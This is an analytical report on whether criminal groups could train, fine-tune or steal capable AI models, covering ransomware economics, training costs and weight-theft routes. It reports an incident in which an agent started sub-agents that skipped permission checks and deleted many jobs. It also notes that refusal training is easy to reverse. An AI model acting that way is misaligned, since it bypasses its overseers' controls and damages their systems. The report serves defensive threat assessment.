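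Black Basta's members fell out over money. An anonymous leaker claimed to have published the group's chats because it had attacked Russian banks, which would break the informal rule that protects criminals in Russia. In Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*, Jeremy Kirk of the security company Intel 471 said its analysts couldn't substantiate those attacks. The leaker also accused Tramp of putting personal profit before the group. By then the group was already failing. According to security researchers quoted in Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*, key members had left for a rival called Cactus, and some operators had taken ransoms without supplying working decryption tools.

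Affiliates also cheat operators. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an affiliate of The Gentlemen known as Azazel set up a separate leak site and kept the proceeds from extorting over two dozen victims. The security company CloudSEK discovered this in October 2026 after finding two of Azazel's servers exposed on the internet. Azazel was unusually skilled and stored several terabytes of stolen data on those servers without relying on the operator. The affiliates most capable of helping with an AI project may therefore also be the most able to leave with the results.

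The administrator of The Gentlemen had earlier accused Qilin of cheating affiliates. In July 2025 the administrator demanded $48,000 from Qilin through a forum's arbitration process, claiming that Qilin had lost a deal with a victim and that the record of the negotiation had disappeared. When asked why they had not complained sooner, the administrator admitted they had been busy writing new ransomware. Group-IB concludes that the administrator had already planned to leave Qilin.

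Arrests can interrupt a project without warning. In June 2024, police in Armenia briefly arrested Tramp, who was on holiday there, and the arrest nearly led to extradition. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in August that Australian police had arrested two alleged members of the extortion group TeamPCP, aged 21 and 23.

Criminals can carry out a ransomware attack together despite a fair amount of distrust, because the attack is short and they are paid when it ends. Training a model would take months of spending before anyone earned anything. The participants would have to trust whoever held the money, and anyone who could copy the weights could sell them or start a rival service. Conti dealt with distrust by showing each coder only a small part of the work. Doing the same in AI research would probably slow it down, because researchers need to see each other's results to decide what to try next.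 Distrust matters much less for fine-tuning, which one person may be able to finish in days.

### Groups that lasted

Some criminals have worked together for many years under changing names. After the authorities took down Dyre, a malware operation, in 2015, its remaining members moved to Trickbot. Trickbot later supplied the infections for the ransomware group Ryuk and then for Conti, which most analysts regard as Ryuk's successor. About 18% of the aliases in a leak of Trickbot's membership also appear in Conti's chats, which leaked separately. A Conti manager known as Bentley told a new employee that the "company" was more than ten years old. The security company Flare found someone it identifies as Bentley disguising malware for another ransomware group, Black Basta, in 2023 and 2024.

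Ransomware brands can also survive police operations and leaks. LockBit came back after the police operation of 2024, and at least seven affiliates seem to have stayed with it, judging by similar usernames before and after. The Gentlemen kept operating after the leak of May 2026 and had the largest share of any named group in Coveware's cases that summer. A group with few permanent staff may recover quickly because it has little to rebuild, though The Gentlemen also say the intruders never reached their most important systems.

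Members also learn from other groups' failures. KELA found that The Gentlemen studied Black Basta's leaked chats to improve its own phishing. A future group could study the same chats to learn how to keep a small team together.

Trickbot is the strongest example of criminals managing a long project, since its developers maintained complicated software for years. A few people who had worked together that long, and had enough savings, could probably sustain an AI project for a year. But Trickbot made money while its developers were still working on it, whereas a half-trained model would earn them nothing.

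## When do criminals develop or adopt new technology?

Ransomware groups write a few important tools themselves and get the rest from others. They rarely invent techniques, but they can adopt newly published ones within days. Researchers disagree about what this means for AI. Some expect groups to keep their current methods as long as those make money, while others think AI agents will remove so many obstacles at once that ransomware will change quickly.

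### What The Gentlemen wrote, bought and copied

The best recent evidence about one group's tools comes from The Gentlemen's leaked chats and from software that investigators collected after its attacks. The administrator writes the encryption program and has good reason not to leave this to anyone else, because whoever controls the program controls the keys that victims pay for. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Gentlemen* (2026), the developers regularly study rival programs, including Babuk, LockBit, Medusa and Qilin. They copy features they think work well, but they don't base their own program on any one rival's code.

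Anybody could download most of the other tools. Ransom-ISAC lists more than two dozen public software projects that members linked to in the chats, many made for security testers.

| Purpose | Where The Gentlemen got the tools |
|---|---|
| Encrypting files | The administrator wrote the program, borrowing features from rivals |
| Managing affiliates | The administrator made the web portal with AI coding help |
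| Controlling infected machines | An affiliate wrote one tool; the group also uses public software, including a program for investigating break-ins |
| Disabling security software | The operators wrote one family of tools and got three more from outside |
| Stealing passwords | An affiliate maintains one tool; many of the others are public |
| Exploring a victim's network | Mostly public tools for security testers |
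| Getting in | Known software flaws, password guessing, and access from brokers |

AI has already sped up some of this work. According to KELA (2026), the administrator claimed to have "vibe-coded" a panel in three days, meaning that an AI model wrote the code from plain-language instructions. Check Point identifies it as the ransomware service's entire administration panel. The administrator also warned colleagues that somebody still has to understand and correct the AI's output.

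The Gentlemen invest most visibly in tools that disable security software. Most operators leave affiliates to find their own, but *Killing me gently*, by the security company ESET, describes a set that The Gentlemen supply to theirs. ESET believes the operators wrote only one family of these tools, which it calls GentleKiller. Its variants, of which there are at least eight, share most of their code, so the developers can add a new technique without starting again. In two cases, they adopted techniques within days of someone else publishing them. The other tools came from outside the group. ESET had thought that only a rival group, Warlock, used one of them, and doesn't know how The Gentlemen got it.

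The known payments for this kind of work are small. In February 2026, the administrator sent about $1,400 in bitcoin to Kunder, the affiliate who wrote the tool for controlling infected machines, and said it was for developing their common cause. Ransom-ISAC also found four payments of around $1,000 each to freelancers, but couldn't tell what they were for. In January, one member told colleagues that a tool for disabling CrowdStrike's security software existed but cost about $5,000.

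### Cl0p's spending on unknown flaws

Cl0p has made the largest known technical investment of this kind. It repeatedly uses zero-day flaws to attack file-transfer software, which companies use to exchange large files, so one flaw can expose every company that runs the product. In its best-known campaign, in 2023, it exploited a flaw in MOVEit and took data relating to more than a thousand organisations.

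A campaign like this takes patience because Cl0p has to choose a product, get an exploit and keep it secret until everything is ready. Once the product's maker notices the attacks, it will fix the flaw. Cl0p has bought exploits from others, so its main contribution may have been recognizing how much money other people's research could make.

RUSI reported signs that Cl0p had trouble managing the many victims of its MOVEit campaign. Somebody has to look through each victim's stolen files, set a price and negotiate, so a better way of breaking in left the group short of people for the work that followed.

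A ransomware group could plausibly spend as much on an AI project as Cl0p spent on one of its exploits, if it expected the project to pay off as quickly.

### The argument that criminals change only when they must

In their RUSI commentary, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl say they think ransomware groups are more like badly run start-ups than research labs. So many organisations have weak security that a group with a working method can keep finding victims. Trying something new takes time and may fail, so most groups keep using the same method until it stops making enough money.

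Their main evidence is the rise of modern ransomware in the late 2010s. The attacks used many techniques that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Groups made more money because they started targeting organisations instead of individuals, and because people directed each attack and tailored the ransom to the victim. They also divided the work among specialists, and some built brands that victims would trust to honour a deal. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect large sums.

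This history only partly supports the contrast between business and technology. Cryptocurrency was a new technology that other people had built for other purposes, and it made a new criminal business possible. AI agents could conceivably do the same, even if no ransomware group ever improves one.

Lyne and MacColl also argue that models which find software flaws won't greatly increase the number of ransomware victims, because groups can already get into plenty of networks. Group-IB reports, for example, that the ransomware group The Gentlemen kept a database of about 14,700 network devices it had already exploited, when it had attacked roughly 94 organisations. Ransom-ISAC cautions that the device count is the operators' unverified claim and may be a boast. Some organisations also own several devices, and many wouldn't be worth extorting. But even if the true number were a tenth of the claim,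 the group would have had far more access than it had used.

Access is also already so cheap that getting it free would hardly change the groups' profits. This argument is weaker for large, well-defended companies, where access costs much more. A ransomware group would gain more from an AI model that could reliably break into those companies than from one that found another thousand small firms.

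### What criminals tell each other about AI

Hughes and colleagues, who work mainly at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, looked for signs of change in criminals' conversations. They searched their collection of forum posts and chat messages for AI terms and product names, and found 97,895 discussions that started between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and December 2025. They then used software to group the discussions by topic.

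Two researchers then read 3,203 discussions closely. They picked some at random, some by topic and the rest with the help of a language model. The discussions found with the model were longer and mostly about AI coding, and would have given a misleading picture on their own. One researcher then read more than 20,000 others. The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions.

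To interpret what they read, they used a six-stage model from earlier research, which treats a new kind of cybercrime much like a start-up. Applied to ransomware, the stages might look like this:

1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Cryptocurrency let groups collect large ransoms from anywhere.
2. **Barriers to entry**, such as skill, limit who can start. Ransomware services lowered them by supplying the software.
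3. **Pathways to scale** let criminals grow beyond experiments. Groups found that organisations could pay far more than individuals.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow that growth. Cl0p had more victims than it could easily handle.
5. **Weak or frustrated defenders** allow the crime to continue. Police often can't arrest suspects who live in Russia.
6. **Saturation** sets a limit, for example when too many criminals compete for the same victims.

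Hughes and colleagues found that AI had done little to lower the barriers to entry. Beginners mostly got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools, because they couldn't recognise mistakes in the code or explain what needed fixing. Skilled programmers saved time, but mainly on ordinary software work. The researchers found no serious malware for sale that included a language model, and almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services. AI had made the most difference to schemes that were already highly automated, such as some romance scams, running fake social media accounts and filling websites with text to earn advertising money.

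In January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding, as programmers in legitimate companies were doing. They used it mostly for general programming rather than for anything specific to cybercrime. Many then complained that they couldn't make any money from the software they had finished.

The researchers think the criminal underground lacks the money, skills and organisation to do original research. Nobody invests in a criminal start-up or protects it from rivals, and the police may shut it down. Criminals are much better at adapting mature technology. Even EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organised criminals, largely repurposed existing systems. Services of this kind usually come from specialist suppliers rather than established crime groups, and a good AI service for criminals might well start the same way.

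An important limit of the study for this question is that it covers forums anyone can join, rather than serious organised crime or invitation-only groups. Hughes and colleagues argue that if criminals had found a really useful way to apply AI, somebody would be selling it or writing tutorials about it on the forums by now. That seems reasonable for a technique that many people would buy, but less convincing when a group wants an advantage over its rivals. The Gentlemen, for instance, give their tools for disabling security software only to trusted affiliates.

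Still, The Gentlemen's private chats give a similar impression of what AI is good for. The administrator, an experienced programmer, used it to build a working panel. Another member, who had asked for technical help, complained that the AI's advice was useless.

### The argument for rapid change

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. Agents could break into a network and spread through it with only occasional supervision, write malware, find unknown flaws, and keep up long conversations with scam victims. Small improvements in each of these tasks could add up, so an agent might make a large difference to a criminal business without being outstanding at any one of them.

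Shortly after the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, Saxe wrote that criminals who wanted a capable agent had until then needed to use a company's service, and the company's records could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for long tasks, and a group could run it privately on eight high-end chips. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

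The Cambridge study can't properly test this prediction because its latest posts date from only a few weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. Its finding that criminals rarely discussed agents comes mostly from a period when the best agents were available only through companies that kept records.

Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, expects AI to change how ransomware attacks work in 2027. Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reports McArdle's talk at a Dublin conference that November. McArdle said ransomware groups had so far used AI to speed up their work, for example by finding the most important data or handling the first stage of a negotiation, but that the overall process, from buying access to threatening to publish data, hadn't changed.

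McArdle predicts that AI tools will find and exploit flaws so quickly that basic access to a network will lose most of its value. Brokers would then try to sell deeper access. Easier attacks would bring in more small groups, and large groups would take over some of them for their technology or affiliates. McArdle's company, TrendAI, sells protection against such attacks, and Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. McArdle's description of the past few years as "pretty stagnant and boring" is easier to trust because it doesn't help sell that protection.

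In December 2025, SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* took a position between the two camps, judging that AI was making ransomware groups faster and helping them work in more languages but hadn't produced a new kind of attack. SentinelLABS added that most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own reports and, less often, from victims who find traces of AI use, so a few striking cases can make the change look larger than it is. In several attacks in 2026, AI agents did much of the work, which strengthens the case for faster change, although people still chose the targets or supervised the agents in at least some of them.

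AI agents would probably change ransomware groups' finances most by replacing affiliates, who keep most of each ransom. If an operator who now keeps 10% could use an agent instead of an affiliate, the operator would earn up to ten times as much from the same attack, before paying for the agent and any work it couldn't do. Even a group that is already profitable would therefore have a strong incentive to experiment.

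Operators still have reasons to keep affiliates, who bring experience and often their own access to victims, and take on much of the risk of arrest. Affiliates could also use agents themselves to attack more victims, and still demand most of the money. Agents might then increase the number of attacks without changing how operators and affiliates work together.

### Is stolen data worth sorting?

Researchers on both sides expect AI to help criminals use stolen data. Ransomware groups often copy entire databases but lack the staff, and sometimes the English, to find the valuable parts. A language model can search documents in many languages. SentinelLABS gives the example of a Russian speaker who might not realise that a file called "Fatura" or "Rechnung", the Turkish and German words for invoice, contains financial information.

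A group can use what it finds in stolen data to put more pressure on the victim, as the extortion group FulcrumSec has done with AI. This may not lead to many more payments, because a more embarrassing document makes the threat worse without making the group's promise to delete the data more believable.

Selling the data to somebody else avoids this problem, and in March 2026 criminals announced a marketplace for doing so, called Leak Bazaar. Harper's *Leak Bazaar* (2026) describes an advertisement that a user called Snow posted on a Russian-language forum on 25 March, aimed at thieves who had taken large amounts of company data from victims who refused to pay. The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs* notes that the advertisements appeared on several forums and presented Leak Bazaar as something like a data-processing business.

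Lyne and MacColl thought marketplaces like Leak Bazaar could create a large secondary market for stolen data if they lasted. Leak Bazaar doesn't seem to have lasted. Ransomware.live's *Leakbazaar*, an entry in a public tracker of extortion sites, records nine victims and no activity from 10 May 2026 to mid-November. WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* still labels the marketplace active, but it also lists only nine victims, with asking prices from $7,000 to $100,000. The asking prices don't show whether anyone bought the data.

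Sellers may have moved to private channels, so the apparent failure of one site doesn't prove there are no buyers. McArdle still expects data sales to grow every year alongside extortion. But sorting data faster will earn a group little unless victims or buyers will pay more for the result, and so far there isn't much evidence that they will.

### Are falling payments forcing groups to change?

Lyne and MacColl think AI agents are unlikely to spread widely among ransomware groups unless existing methods become much less profitable. By one measure, their profitability has already started to fall. Groups claimed far more victims in 2025 without earning more in total, so their income per claimed victim fell by at least a third, though false entries on leak sites exaggerate the drop.

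Groups have responded partly by attacking more often. Check Point Research reports that ransomware reached record levels in the third quarter of 2026. The Gentlemen competed for affiliates by offering them a larger share of each ransom. In December 2025, a forum user advertised for English speakers to phone American companies, probably to press victims to pay. Ransom-ISAC links this user to The Gentlemen with moderate confidence. None of these changes needs new technology, as Lyne and MacColl would expect. However, when fewer victims pay, a group has to do more work for each ransom, which makes it more attractive to have AI agents do some of it.

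The Cambridge researchers found a clearer case of falling income leading people to use AI. From 2024 onwards, forum members who ran websites for advertising money complained that their earnings were falling, partly because people were asking chatbots instead of searching Google. They responded by using language models to produce many more pages, hoping to make up for earning less on each one. Some people who made money from fake online relationships responded to lower income by giving fewer customers more personal attention at higher prices, rather than by automating more.

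Criminals also adopt technology without this kind of pressure. The forum members who started using Claude in early 2026 probably did so mainly because it had become better at coding and they had little to lose by trying it. The Gentlemen's administrator built a panel with AI in only three days, while the group was growing quickly.

Lyne and MacColl's argument works better for changes that require a group to give up money or time now for an uncertain return. Running an open-weight agent on rented machines doesn't have to be one of these. A group could try it on a few victims, compare the results with those of its affiliates, and stop if it lost money. Falling payments make such a trial more likely, but it may be cheap enough that a curious affiliate would try it even if payments weren't falling.

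## Could a criminal group train a capable model from scratch?

A large criminal group could probably pay for one modest training run. Renting the chips would cost about $5.5 million at late-2026 prices. But the group would struggle to rent a thousand chips without attracting attention and to find people who knew how to train a model. It would also have little reason to try, because it could download a better model for free.

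### What one run costs

A simple rule gives the approximate amount of arithmetic in a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights. When a model predicts the next token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those.

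Suppose a group wants a model with 30 billion active parameters and trains it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words:

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. The run would then take about 1.9 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 1,000 chips. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $4 million to $6 million.

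Current rents are near the top of that range. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which makes the run cost about $5.5 million. A new customer might pay more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the price customers paid was $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

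The estimate also assumes a skilled team. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and it takes engineers a lot of work to reduce the delays. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that two Chinese AI companies got only 15 to 35% of their chips' maximum speed during pretraining. At those rates, the same run would cost about $6 million to $15 million.

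Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several well-known models. The last column below shows what that much compute would cost on rented H100s, using the assumptions of the worked example.

| Model | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2.7 | $5.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight, December 2025) | 4.2 | $8.6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, January 2026) | 5.8 | $12 million |
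| GPT-4 (closed, March 2023) | 21 | $43 million |
| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025; speculative) | 66 | $135 million |
| Grok 4 (closed, July 2025; speculative) | 500 | $1 billion |

More arithmetic doesn't always produce a better model. DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth as much arithmetic to train as the original GPT-4, but it scores 146 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with GPT-4's 126. Its developers had better methods and almost three more years of other people's research to learn from. A criminal group that spent $5.5 million without that expertise might get a much worse model than the table suggests.

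### What developers spend

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of a frontier training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates count energy and hardware wear rather than the market price of renting the hardware, so they can be well below the figures in the last column of the table.

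Developers spend much more on computing than these runs cost. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the company's prospectus, which reports $5.6 billion in spending on computing power in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times what ransomware groups are known to have received in all of 2025. Much of this money goes to serving customers, so the totals overstate what a model costs, but they show how far ahead the leading companies are.

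Smaller developers are a fairer comparison. Denain and Wu estimate from stock-market filings that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on computing for research and development over 12 months. Either sum is far more than even a leading ransomware operator seems to earn. The final training runs of released models accounted for only 23% of this spending at MiniMax, 12% at Z.ai and, in 2024, about 10% at OpenAI. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never released.

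If the final run made up a similar share of the criminal group's costs, the whole project would cost between $24 million and $58 million. The group might spend less by copying published methods. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can do this, but only MiniMax clearly fit that pattern, and three companies are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

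### DeepSeek's famous figure

People who think training is cheap often cite DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In December 2024, it reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. DeepSeek used H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower connections between chips.

The figure is plausible and can be used to check the worked example. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second. The worked example therefore generously assumes that a criminal group would use its chips slightly more efficiently than DeepSeek did.

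DeepSeek's report said that the $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of collecting data. In 2025, DeepSeek gave a figure of $294,000 for R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, but that covered only the extra training on top of V3. Neither figure is an estimate of what a new team would have to spend to get the same result.

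### Data, engineers and failed runs

Data would probably be the easiest part. In 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, published FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. That is enough for the worked example, though leading developers also train on code, licensed material and AI-generated text that they don't share.

The example uses 500 tokens for each parameter. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla suggested that about 20 tokens per parameter would make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Developers now use far more, and Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models use about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The extra training data lets a smaller model perform well, and a smaller model takes less computing power to run. A group planning thousands of attacks would probably make the same choice.

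Keeping the run going would be harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. At the same rate per chip, a group with 1,000 chips would have an interruption about every two days. Its staff would need to save the model's progress regularly, find the broken part and restart.

A mistake in the data or the settings is harder to notice than a hardware fault, and may only show up weeks later, when the model turns out to be worse than expected. Large developers reduce this risk by testing their choices on small models first. A group that could afford only one full-sized run might lose all the money it spent to a mistake that an experienced team would have caught.

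Even successful pretraining wouldn't give the group a useful agent. The model could continue a piece of text, but it wouldn't reliably follow instructions or keep working towards a goal. To teach a model these skills, developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many practice tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely.

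For a hacking agent, the practice tasks would have to include realistic computer networks and a reliable way to tell whether each attempt worked. Building these is a large software project. The chips also do less useful arithmetic per hour at this stage, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts.

### Which obstacle is hardest to get around?

Cost alone wouldn't stop the richest groups, but they would have trouble renting enough chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that even 64 H100s were hard to find and that half the suppliers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out. With 64 chips, the run in the worked example would take more than three years. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that supply had fallen to zero.

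Suppliers can therefore be choosy. SemiAnalysis found that most large suppliers preferred contracts of at least a year, and that customers on those terms paid about $2.35 an hour for an H100 in March. Renting 1,000 chips for a year at that price would cost over $20 million, although the run needs them for less than three months. The group could try to sublet them afterward, as some legitimate customers do, but it would then have to deal with even more people while hiding its purpose.

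Buying the chips would cost more. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a new price index gives an asking price of $324,438 for a machine with eight new H100s. The group would need 125 of these machines, which would cost about $41 million, and would also have to pay for a building, power and fast connections between the machines. A supplier might also check who was buying or renting so many chips.

A criminal group could steal computing power instead of paying for it, but it would be hard to train a large model that way. Criminals have long mined cryptocurrency on hijacked machines, which works even when the computers are scattered and often go offline. A large training run needs many fast, closely linked chips for weeks. Few such chips sit idle, so the paying customer would probably notice someone else using them.

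Finding staff is probably the hardest obstacle for a ransomware group, since no known group has hired anyone with pretraining experience. A scam syndicate with billions of dollars could offer much higher wages, but many of these syndicates work from Southeast Asia, where chips may become harder to get. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in November 2026 to hold server shipments to four countries in the region as the United States tightened controls on Chinese access to chips.

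Delay would also reduce the model's value and could make it obsolete before anyone used it. Preparing the data, running experiments and finishing the later training could easily take a new team a year. Over a similar period, from DeepSeek-R1's update in May 2025 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, open-weight models gained about nine points on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

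### Why train a model when better ones are free?

Even a group that solved all these problems would spend millions of dollars on a model worse than one it could download. The worked example uses less computing power than DeepSeek-V3.2, which is a year old. Newer open-weight models are even better, and trail the best closed models by only a few months.

A downloaded model also comes with the later training that makes it useful as an agent. Epoch AI had Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

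A group might still want to train its own model for secrecy, since no outside developer would have a copy to study. The model would also never have learned to refuse requests. But refusal training is already easy to reverse, and a group can keep its use of a downloaded model private by running it on its own machines. The added secrecy is therefore worth much less than the cost of training. This is also a reason to doubt criminal sellers who say they trained their own language model.

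The supply of free models could shrink. EconoTimes reports that American limits on computing power could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's Kimi models from six months to a year or longer. If companies stopped publishing strong models altogether, criminals would fall further behind the frontier each month, but they would still have the models they had already downloaded. Continuing to train one of those would be much cheaper than training a new one from scratch, and a group with enough money for pretraining could spend all of it on the later stages of training instead.

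### Small models for one job

Training from scratch is affordable when the model only has to do one narrow job. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the speed in the worked example, one H100 would finish in about four hours, for $12. Even if a beginner used the chip a tenth as efficiently, the run would cost about $120.

A model this small might guess passwords, solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, or sort stolen files. In 2017, academic researchers trained a small network called PassGAN on leaked passwords and found that it guessed some that conventional tools had missed. Criminals have plenty of leaked passwords to train on, but much less data for some other jobs. A group that wanted to predict which victims would pay might have records of only a few hundred negotiations, and a spreadsheet could work about as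 well as a neural network.

Training these models doesn't require a large team or a conspicuous order of chips, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice it. The models could make parts of a criminal business more efficient, but they wouldn't give the group an agent that can plan an attack. For many narrow jobs, a programmer would save time by adapting a downloaded model instead of training one from scratch.

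### What could change the answer?

Training will probably get cheaper. If better algorithms keep halving the required computing power every eight months, a model as good as the worked example would cost about $700,000 in two years. That assumes GPU rental prices stay steady, but the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Cheaper training would let more groups afford to train a model, but it would also help companies improve the open-weight models that these groups could use for free instead.

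AI could also do some of the work of the engineers the group lacks, which could make staffing less of an obstacle fairly quickly. Coding agents can already write much of the software for a training run, and a better one might watch for failures, plan experiments and explain the results to a competent programmer. But the group would still need the chips, and an agent good enough to manage a training project would probably be more useful for attacking victims directly. Automated research seems more likely to help criminals improve downloaded models, where each experiment costs less and one person can check the results.

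A state could provide almost everything a criminal group lacks, including chips, engineers and protection from the police. North Korea already directs large cryptocurrency thefts, while Russia mostly tolerates its ransomware groups. But a government that built a strong model would have reason to keep the weights away from criminals who might sell them. It could instead let a group use the model for particular operations and cut off access if the group became a problem.

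## Could criminals steal or copy a frontier model?

No criminal group has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Stealing a model would cost a group far less than training one, and ransomware groups already have some of the necessary skills. But they would face stronger defences than they usually do, and free models would probably catch up with the stolen one within months. A gang could also train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs without breaking in, but it would gain much less from this than an AI company would.

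### How a thief might reach the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and used their views to estimate how likely each method was to work for each of five classes of attacker. The third class includes both company insiders and the best-known ransomware groups, because defending against either takes a similar investment.

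| Method | Criminal syndicate or insider | Leading state hackers, standard operation |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Widening access after getting in | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 40–60% | Over 80% |
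| Going through a vendor that holds information | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Getting an accomplice hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% |

These percentages make theft look easier than it is. They assume an average technology company with only basic security. They also count a method as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Each figure describes whoever in the class is best at that method. For example, an employee who already has an account may find it easy to widen their access, but a ransomware group has to get in first. On the other hand, the estimates date from before AI agents could do much of the work of an attack.

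RAND also describes five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Level 2 should stop most professional opportunists, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A company at level 3 keeps its weights in a few central places and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Several people have to approve sensitive access, and an elite outside team regularly tests the defences. Level 4, which should stop most standard operations by states, adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights.

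### Which attackers do developers claim to stop?

Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are intended to stop criminal groups. It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document, reports that they are also intended to stop hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that can combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers.

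Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against sophisticated insiders, so a gang might steal the weights by bribing the right engineer. ASL-3 originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes as minor. Anthropic's claim is narrower than RAND's level 3, which covers insiders.

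Anthropic lists ten notable controls, including limits on how much data can leave its network, approval by two people for access to weights, and a rule that only approved software can run. Administrators of its cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour. In the published version, Anthropic hides caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protection is. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights that would alert its security team if anyone accessed them.

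An accident at Anthropic showed how activity on sensitive machines can go unnoticed. An employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the deletions, and a thief who copied files would not have left such obvious damage. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines.

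Other developers' written security targets may be lower. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended only RAND's level 2 for models that could give substantial help with serious cyberattacks. RAND didn't design that level to stop syndicates or insiders. Google's actual security may be much better than its framework recommends, since the company has defended itself against state hackers for many years.

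Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that all frontier developers reach roughly level 4 security once models can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research. The company says it can't commit to this unless others do the same. That level of security would also make theft by criminals harder, but the policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so a model could become very useful to ransomware groups before it triggered the recommendation.

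### What ransomware groups do well

Ransomware groups are experienced at using stolen logins. CyberScoop reports that affiliates of the crime collective ShinyHunters took 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 companies' accounts in 34 hours. An access token lets its holder into a system without a password, often until it expires. Such tokens would be less useful against a company that also checks for a physical security key, an approved device and an approved location, as Anthropic says it does.

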